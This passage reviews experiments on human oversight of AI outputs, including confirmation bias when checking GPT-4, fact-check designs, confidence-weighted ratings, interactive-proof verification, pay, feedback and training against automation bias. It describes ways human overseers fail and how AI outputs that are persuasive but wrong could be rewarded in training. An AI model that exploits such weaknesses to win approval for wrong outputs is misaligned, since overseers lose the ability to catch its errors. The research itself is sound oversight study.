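### Twenty minutes of web research

Those participants could consult only the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and more time in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban.

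For each question, people first estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and estimated the probabilities again. They gave their final estimates after about 20 minutes of web research without AI tools. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%). About half of the people also got six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

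| | With research questions | Without research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, everyone | 73% | 74% |
| Right answers, first wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Right answers, second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |
| Average log-odds given to the right answer | 1.15 | 1.31 |

The research questions did not improve accuracy. In the first wave, people who had them were significantly less accurate. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when people earned a bonus for right answers and could stop when further research seemed pointless, but that wave was also smaller. Over both waves, scores varied so little from person to person that, by a rough calculation, any true gain is unlikely to exceed one percentage point.

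The research questions made people more doubtful of GPT-4's answers only when those answers were right. People with the questions moved less towards GPT-4's correct answers than people without them did, but just as far towards its wrong ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

In both groups, web research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. People had some ability to spot errors, since over the whole process they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

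Average scores can hide this problem because they rise whenever people trust a mostly right AI more. Among people without the research questions, the research roughly doubled the odds they gave to the right answer. But GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so adding $d$ to the log-odds of every answer it gave, right or wrong, would also have raised the log-odds of the right answer, by $0.75d-0.25d=0.5d$ on average.

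The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 points among people who saw the answers. Copying every GPT-4 answer would have earned 75%. The scores of people who saw the answers clustered around that figure, which suggests that GPT-4's answers largely determined their scores, even after hours of research. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to work without AI.

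### Evidence that fits both answers

The Lojban questions show how research can raise confidence without providing evidence. One asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in the verb, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, on the grounds that it means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". Its research questions, shortened here, were:

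1. What exactly does *klaku* mean? (high priority)
2. What exactly does *krixa* mean? (high priority)
3. Do the opening words mean "At the funeral, I"? (medium priority)
4. Does the rest of the phrase mean "can only"? (medium priority)
5. Is there a better translation than either option? (low priority)
6. Could an idiom or nuance of Lojban matter? (low priority)

Looking up the two verbs could show which option is right. Both options use the same opening words and the same phrase for "can only", so confirming those two details shows only that GPT-4 knows some Lojban. Suppose someone starts out 75% sure of GPT-4's answer and treats each confirmation as twice as likely if the answer is right as if it is wrong. Their odds rise from 3 to $3\times2\times2=12$, so they are now 92% sure without any evidence that favours one option.

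Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. People expected GPT-4 to be right, and may have become surer of its conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. The participants' written explanations fit this account. The published version of the paper quotes people who had become surer of wrong answers. One had found nothing that "specifically disputed" GPT-4's answer to a medical question and concluded that it must be correct. Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong.

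For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was 55% for the research questions it had marked as high priority. People may also have followed the research questions mechanically, or had less attention left for their own ideas. This helps explain why the research questions didn't help, but not why confidence in wrong answers also rose among people who never saw them.

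Lack of knowledge could explain some of that rise, since a person with no legal training might read the rule that refutes an answer without realising that it does. GPT-4's errors may also have been on misleading questions, for which a web search turns up more support for the wrong answer than for the right one and would mislead even an unbiased person. To separate these explanations from confirmation bias, researchers could randomly assign people to research the same questions with or without first seeing the AI's answer. If confidence in the wrong answer rose as much in both groups, confirmation bias would not be the cause. If it rose more among those who had seen the answer, hiding the answer during research should help, unless overseers can guess it anyway, as in the implicit consultancy effect.

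Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker among experts, or with stronger oversight methods than the ones they tested.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

GPT-4's research questions suggested where to look, but people still had to find the evidence. An AI can do that too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how much of an AI's fact-check people should see. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot had given users, and had specially trained raters label each one as accurate or inaccurate.

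The researchers then built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that reached that verdict.

The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62% or lower. The AI's verdict was right on 60.5% of them. Ten separate groups of online workers, averaging about 70 people each, rated such sentences. One group had no help, and the other nine each saw different parts of the fact-check.

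| What raters saw | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fact-check | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no significant change | no significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two fact-checks with opposite verdicts | no significant change | no significant change | 64.9% |

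The figure of about 45% is calculated from the other two in its row. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its overall verdict and its confidence. When they saw the overall verdict alone, the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong was not quite significant. The fact-checks carried several warnings that they could be misleading, but raters still over-relied on the AI.

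Only the quotations, shown with the search results, significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This makes sense because a quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who don't see that conclusion have to draw their own. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, everyone knew GPT-4's conclusion before they started their research.

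The two opposing fact-checks did not cause over-reliance, but they didn't help either. They were a weak form of debate, because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides and the combined text was twice as long as any other version. Some raters may have ignored it.

The benefit of quotations is less certain than the table suggests. It was the only significant result among nine comparisons with the unaided group (p = 0.023), and it disappeared in a later round with more practised raters. The researchers asked raters how confident they were but did not analyse the answers, so the study provides evidence about over-reliance but does not show whether people who saw only quotations were also less confident when they were wrong.

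### Using the AI's confidence to decide whose rating counts

Jain and colleagues did not intend people to rate every sentence. Over the whole set of 1,918, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unaided individuals. They therefore let the AI's verdict stand when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters otherwise. If people handle a share $s$ of the outputs, and the human vote is right on a fraction $h$ of these while the AI is right on a fraction $a$, overall accuracy changes by

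$$s(h-a)$$

The 280 sentences made up 14.6% of the set. Without help, the human vote was right on 71.3% of them, 10.8 percentage points more than the AI. Sending these sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. When raters saw search results and quotations, their vote was right on 84.5% of the 280, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

Part of that second gain probably came from practice, since many of the raters who saw the quotations could have taken part in earlier rounds. In the later round, overall accuracy with practised raters was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to make the gain look somewhat larger than it would be on new material.

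Routing also misses the errors that the AI makes with higher confidence. The AI's 87.7% accuracy corresponds to about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people rated. No person saw the other 125 or so, so better help for raters can't catch them. They make up most of the errors left at 91.3% accuracy. With an AI whose confidence hardly varies, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the audit described earlier, people would review almost none of the errors.

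### Weighting ratings by human confidence

Developers could also use raters' confidence to decide how much each rating counts. The UK AI Security Institute asks whether training would improve if developers gave less weight to choices a rater was unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is poorly calibrated.

In theory, the gain could be large. Suppose several raters judge an output that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that their errors are independent. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if rater $i$ approves the output and $-1$ if the rater rejects it, and let $c_i$ be that rater's confidence in the judgment. If everyone is calibrated, the log-odds that the output is right are

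$$L=\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$$

If two raters each approve an output with 60% confidence and a third rejects it with 90% confidence, a simple majority vote approves it. A vote weighted by confidence rejects it, because the odds that the output is right are $1.5\times1.5\times\frac19=0.25$, or a probability of 20%.

Now suppose the rater who rejected it is overconfident and is right only 60% of the time when claiming 90%. The true odds are $1.5\times1.5\times\frac{1}{1.5}=1.5$, a probability of 60%. The majority was right to approve the output, but the most overconfident rater overruled them because of the weighting.

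A rater's overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if it is the same on every kind of output. Developers can mix in outputs whose quality they already know, measure how often the rater is right at each level of confidence, and adjust the rater's stated confidence to match. They can also discard the rater's least confident judgments, since the more confident ones are still more likely to be right, as they were in Khan and colleagues' debates.

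Overconfidence does more damage when it is concentrated on convincing errors. Suppose raters approve 60 right outputs, each with 80% confidence, and 20 wrong ones, and each approval rewards the model. If all approvals count equally, a quarter of the reward goes to wrong outputs. Weighting each approval by the log-odds of the rater's confidence would cut that share to 9% if raters had only 60% confidence in the wrong outputs. But if the wrong outputs were so persuasive that raters approved them with 95% confidence, the same weighting would raise the share to 41%. In that case, discarding every approval below 85% confidence would leave only wrong outputs.

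That is an extreme example, but the training that Wen and colleagues tested shifted judges' confidence in this direction. Developers who weighted such ratings by confidence would reward the model more for the errors that people find most convincing. Having raters do research first may not solve this, because it made participants in Recchia and colleagues' study more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. Adjusting for overconfidence using outputs already known to be right or wrong would catch the problem only if those outputs included equally convincing errors.

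Giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters has a different flaw. It would give full weight to Overseer B, who was perfectly calibrated but contributed nothing because B was equally sure of every output. Developers should therefore also check whether a rater's confidence is higher for right outputs than for wrong ones.

### How many checks are enough

An overseer's confidence after a check depends on how convincing the check felt. The overseer could instead base it on how likely each check was to expose an error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) develops this idea mathematically. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. In the paper, the prover is an LLM and the verifier is a person who can make mistakes.

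The claim stays fixed during the review. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the LLM supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

The guarantee depends on two error rates. Let $q$ be the highest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly. Let $e$ be the highest probability that the person carries it out incorrectly. To be safe, the analysis allows for the possibility that a badly executed check always passes. A false claim is then certain to fail only if the check would expose it and the person makes no mistake, so the probability that it passes is at most

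$$\bar q=1-(1-e)(1-q)$$

A false claim passes $n$ such checks with probability at most $\bar q^{\,n}$. If the LLM always supplies what each check needs, a true claim passes all of them with probability at least $(1-e)^n$. The table shows both bounds for checks that miss a false claim 20% of the time ($q=0.2$).

| Checks | False claim accepted, person errs on 10% | True claim accepted, person errs on 10% | False claim accepted, person errs on 2% | True claim accepted, person errs on 2% |
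|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 28% | at least 90% | at most 22% | at least 98% |
| 2 | at most 7.8% | at least 81% | at most 4.7% | at least 96% |
| 3 | at most 2.2% | at least 73% | at most 1.0% | at least 94% |

Suppose an organisation wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. A reviewer who errs on 10% of checks can't guarantee both with any number of checks, because each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. A reviewer who errs on 2% can do so with two to five checks. Simply telling reviewers to check more could therefore have much the same effect as general doubt.

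A reviewer can decide how many checks to run as they go. They start with an evidence value of 1, divide it by $\bar q$ after every passed check, and accept the claim once the value reaches 20. This keeps the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, because the value for a false claim doesn't grow on average, however the LLM adapts its replies. Under this rule, checking the shared words in the Lojban translations would not have raised the evidence value. Such a check passes whichever option is right, so $q$ and $\bar q$ are both 1.

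Checks with a known $q$ are hard to find. The paper's main example is a conference schedule that an LLM claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two places at once, and repeatedly draws one at random to check. If the schedule breaks at least one of $J$ requirements, each draw has at least a $1/J$ chance of picking a broken one, whatever the LLM says. But with 100 requirements and a 10% error rate per check, the organiser would need 332 passed checks to get the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, and a good schedule would almost never pass them all. Checking each requirement once would be far more sensible.

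Random checks work much better when one error affects many of them. For example, a reviewer can test whether an LLM has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly without redoing the multiplication. A well-known test with random numbers exposes a wrong result at least half the time. In the paper's example, five such tests keep the chance of accepting a wrong result to 3.3% and accept a right one at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication is an exact check in principle, but a person might make a mistake, so the bound on accepting a wrong result is 6.2%. This comparison depends on assumed human error rates. If the full multiplication were half as hard as the example assumes, it would also meet both of the example's accuracy targets.

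Nobody has measured these error rates in people. An average success rate from an experiment would not be enough, because the guarantee must hold for every reply the LLM might give, including accurate but confusing ones. Many outputs, such as legal advice or a research plan, also have no complete list of requirements to draw from.

Without checks of known strength, questioning may reveal little when the problem is too hard for the verifier. The paper reports simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers against questions from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the right initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any change. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. One possible explanation is that Haiku challenged only the parts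 it partly understood, and the errors may have been elsewhere.

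## Pay, feedback and training, and whether effects last

Checks don't help if overseers skip them, and careful review is tiring. Organisations can try to encourage careful review by paying overseers for right judgments or holding them responsible for wrong ones. They can also train overseers or tell them when they have made a mistake. Pay can make overseers try harder, but extra effort improves their judgments only if they can tell a wrong output from a right one.

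### What extra effort is worth

Suppose an overseer examines some outputs carefully and approves the rest unread. The AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a bonus makes the overseer examine another 50% of all outputs. If they reject 60% of the wrong outputs they examine and 2% of the right ones, they become 2.1 percentage points more accurate. If they instead reject 20% of both, the same extra effort makes them 8 points less accurate.

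To pay raters for accuracy, an organisation must know which outputs were right. It can know this for outputs it has already verified and for those that later events prove right or wrong, but not for outputs that nobody can judge. Paying raters for agreeing with each other instead would reward them for making the same mistakes.

Pay alone has had modest effects so far. It made participants in a study by Marcoccia and colleagues somewhat more accurate when their AI was bad, but it made no significant difference when Recchia and colleagues showed people two arguments.

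### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven trick questions similar to the bat-and-ball puzzle, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind first. Most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

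The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% right when its answers were wrong. Correct answers from the chatbot therefore raised accuracy by 25 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 14, though the paper's abstract gives the drop as 15.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's overall confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. If exactly half were wrong, people with access were right about 51% of the time, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points. The gap was about 20 points for people without access. People who happened to see more wrong chatbot answers were not significantly less confident than the rest.

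Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three experiments combined. The combined figure includes people whom the researchers rushed or paid. In the remaining combined cases, people rejected the wrong advice and either answered correctly (19.7%) or still got the question wrong (7.1%).

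Both figures are higher than the share of all questions on which the chatbot misled someone. In the first experiment, people consulted it on about half of the questions, so they accepted a wrong answer on roughly 42% of the questions it was set to get wrong. Some of them would have given that answer anyway. People without the chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong, and someone who had already thought of the tempting answer before the chatbot gave it still counts as having followed the advice. The 14-point fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of harm than the acceptance rate.

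In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the pooled analysis, when rushed participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its advice and answered correctly in 6.2% of cases. In another 13.8%, they rejected the advice but still got the question wrong, perhaps partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer. An overseer who only has to reject a bad output might do better, since the participants also had to find the right answer.

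### Pay and feedback together

The third experiment tested whether people would resist wrong advice if they had a financial incentive and could learn from their mistakes. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got no bonus or feedback. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot.

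| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, when they consulted the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice, when they consulted the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers, chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers, chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers, question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with pay and feedback rejected wrong advice more than twice as often and followed right advice slightly more often. Their doubt was calibrated, so it would raise accuracy whatever the AI's error rate. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they consulted.

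Because the same people got both the pay and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them worked. Feedback alone might have been enough, because someone who copies the chatbot's answer and is told it was wrong learns that the chatbot makes mistakes and that the questions are harder than they look. To separate the effects, researchers would also need a group with only pay and a group with only feedback.

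Much of the improvement also had little to do with the AI. Accuracy rose by 22 points on the question without the chatbot, more than on the questions with it. People who used the chatbot once or not at all also improved, from 42% to 60% on the questions the chatbot was set to get wrong. Pay and feedback seem to have made people better at trick questions in general, or more careful with them, which would have helped them notice the chatbot's mistakes. Overseers who can't solve the problem themselves would probably benefit less.

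In this experiment, Shaw and Nave measured confidence after every question. It averaged 82% when people had access to the chatbot and 78% when they did not, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Pay and feedback did not significantly change confidence, so any drop in overconfidence came mainly from people getting more questions right.

Reasoning ability and trust in AI also predicted whether people accepted wrong advice or corrected it. Across the three experiments, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test had 63% lower odds of accepting a wrong answer, while people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had 4.4 times the odds. These are correlations, but they fit the view that motivation helps most when people are able to find the error.

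### Making people answerable

Aviation researchers studied similar problems in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the flying. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the computer doesn't report it, from commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the computer. One proposed remedy was accountability, meaning that people expect to have to justify what they did.

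Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their performance in a simulated cockpit showed less automation bias. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making some professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator did not significantly change their performance. A later analysis found that pilots who felt accountable, whichever group they were in, made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

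In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat using an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. So accountability helped students whose aid often failed, but it made no clear difference to pilots. An organisation can easily require overseers to sign their approvals, but the pilot results suggest this may not make them feel responsible.

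### Teaching people about the errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that compared several kinds of instruction. In the experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a simple flight simulation. They tracked a moving target, watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. An automated aid announced the events, but it missed six of them and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

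One group of students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another learned that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of each group saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
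| Taught about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only teaching people about the errors significantly reduced how often they followed wrong instructions. The order to verify, the word on the screen and a second crew member each made no significant difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors. To avoid those, people would have to watch the gauges all the time, whereas with a wrong instruction they at least know when to look.

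According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with Skitka's result if "prevented" means "eliminated", because the students who benefited most still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

### Practice with a machine that fails

People may believe a warning more readily after they have seen the machine fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed data from 23. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check everything it reported by opening the relevant readings.

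The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults shown to one group, but it worked perfectly for the other group. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Failures during training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
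| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were tiny, but the difference between them at the first missed alarm was large and statistically significant. By the second, it had almost disappeared. The group given the training did equally well both times, so the effect of the training had lasted. The other group had caught up, presumably because the first missed alarm taught them what the training had taught the others. The training helped by teaching people this before a failure mattered.

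Practice with missed alarms did not protect people from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by their group with the reverse result, in which people who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. People seem to learn which function of a machine to distrust. This helps calibration because they don't start to doubt everything, but it means training has to include every kind of failure that matters. For example, a programmer who has practised spotting function names invented by a coding agent may be no better at noticing that the agent left out a security check.

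About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to refute it. More effort would not have helped them, because they already had the evidence and either did not understand it or gave it too little weight.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a related experiment that varied how long people used an aid before it failed, and whether this was its first or second failure. Failures affected people more strongly than error-free use did. This is encouraging for training, because a few planted failures may outweigh many routine successes. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, by contrast, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

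### Doctors with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to write prompts and evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers gave half of the doctors recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

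| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the groups' reasoning scores differed by about 28 points on those three.

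The trial shows that training of this kind does not fully protect doctors from errors in AI advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. There was also no group without AI, so doctors given flawed recommendations may have scored lower because the errors misled them, or because they lacked the correct advice that helped the other group. Only the first would be automation bias. The advice was also far worse than a doctor would normally expect, with errors in three of the six cases.

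### Scored feedback on confidence

Training can also aim at confidence directly. In calibration training, people state how sure they are of each judgment, learn whether it was right, and receive a score. The squared error behind the Brier score suits this purpose because people get the best expected score by stating their true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$ and a person states $c$, their expected penalty is

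$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on what the person says, and it is zero when $c=p$. Someone who is right 70% of the time but always claims 95% confidence has an average penalty of 0.27, compared with 0.21 if they claimed 70%.

The difference is small and luck affects every score, so people need many judgments to learn from it. Someone who says 80% and is right 70% of the time would need about 80 such judgments before the shortfall was clearly more than chance. Weather forecasters get that many results quickly, but an overseer who learns whether they were right about one output a month would need more than six years.

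People can learn quickly when they get a lot of feedback. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments, each followed by detailed feedback. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others, so an overseer trained on quiz questions may still be overconfident about code.

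Feedback appears to be essential. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study, who had no practice with feedback, overestimated their scores even when offered extra pay for accurate estimates. But feedback doesn't remove every kind of overconfidence. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates received a score and the right answer after each session, yet were still overconfident when they felt nearly certain.

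A more basic limit of calibration training is that it could turn the overconfident Overseer A into the perfectly calibrated Overseer B, who was no better at recognising a wrong output. To improve that ability, the feedback would have to explain what was wrong with the output, so that the overseer could recognise the same flaw elsewhere.

### Which effects have worn off

Most experiments on these interventions last a single session, as de Jong points out, so there is little evidence on how people respond to them after weeks or months. Some claims that prompts and warnings become less effective over time are based on measurements, while others are predictions.

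Anthropic found that its paid testers refused a dangerous command less often late in a session than early on. Researchers have also measured habituation to computer security warnings, which people learn to dismiss automatically. De Jong cites a 2015 brain-imaging study in which varying the warnings' appearance reduced this habituation.

De Jong predicts that reflection prompts, such as those that ask for an objection or a first answer, will also wear off as people learn to respond without thinking. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a permanent disclaimer. Both predictions are plausible, but neither paper tested them. A prompt that requires a new answer each time may wear off more slowly than a warning that people can click away, or people may learn to type the same empty phrase every time.

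Practice with failures had a more lasting effect, at least in the short term. During Bahner and colleagues' 100-minute test, the students who had experienced missed alarms opened 19 readings per minute while nothing seemed to be wrong, compared with 14 for the others. The difference did not shrink significantly over the first nine faults, although the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a gradual decline.

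Pressure at work could also lead people to drop an intervention that still works. De Jong notes that organisations often adopt AI to save time, and that people with productivity targets may not keep up a step that slows every decision. Competitors can offer the same AI without the extra step.

### When errors become rare

Attention also drops when an aid is usually right. Skitka tested this with 80 students and 100 events in the same flight simulation. Half the students had an automated aid, which failed to announce six of the events. These students missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without an aid missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew their gauges were always right.

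These students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, perhaps because they were also busy tracking the target. So an overseer can know that an AI makes mistakes and still fail to watch for them, and telling that overseer the AI's true error rate would help little. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

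An organisation can plant errors so that reviewers see them more often. If a reviewer sees 200 outputs a week and one contains a serious error, adding ten planted errors raises the error rate from 0.5% to about 5%. Because the organisation knows where the planted errors are, it can give immediate feedback and pay for catching them, as Shaw and Nave did for right answers. It can also measure whether the reviewer's attention is slipping. But Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers would become alert mainly to the kinds of error that the organisation thinks to plant.

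### Dependence on the prompt

An intervention that keeps working could make people dependent on it. De Jong warns that people who reflect only when the software asks them to may never form the habit, or may lose it, and would then be worse off if the software changed. This too is a prediction. Some studies have followed people's use of AI for longer, including one of chess players in which whether they improved depended on how they used AI feedback. De Jong notes that research on repeated use has mostly examined trust and reliance, and has not established whether people keep their ability to reason independently.

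*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by measuring how well people did once they no longer had help. In August 2026, 704 people practised on ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, most could get help from an LLM assistant, which gave only guidance unless they explicitly requested the full answer.

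After each practice problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback in a short message written by an LLM. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. A further group received both the feedback and the points, and two groups received neither, one of which also had no assistant.

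| | Problems on which people requested the full answer | Right answers on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Metacognitive feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Reward | 15% | 58% |
| Both | 10% | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would request a full answer, and it raised their odds of answering a test question correctly by about 50%. Both results were significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in two-sided tests. The reward made people use the assistant less overall, but it had no significant effect on requests for full answers or on test performance.

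The feedback seems to have worked by breaking a habit of requesting full answers. About as many people requested a full answer at least once with the feedback as without it. But after requesting one, people with the feedback requested another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it.

The study measured how much work people handed over to the assistant and how much they learned, but not whether they accepted wrong outputs. The researchers had designed the assistant to give correct answers. The feedback also didn't make people better at predicting their test scores, or make their confidence a better guide to which of their answers were right. Similar feedback might tell overseers that they had approved the last twenty outputs without opening a source, and they might then open more sources. The test came straight after practice, so it is also unknown whether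 people would have kept the new habit the next time they used an assistant without the feedback.
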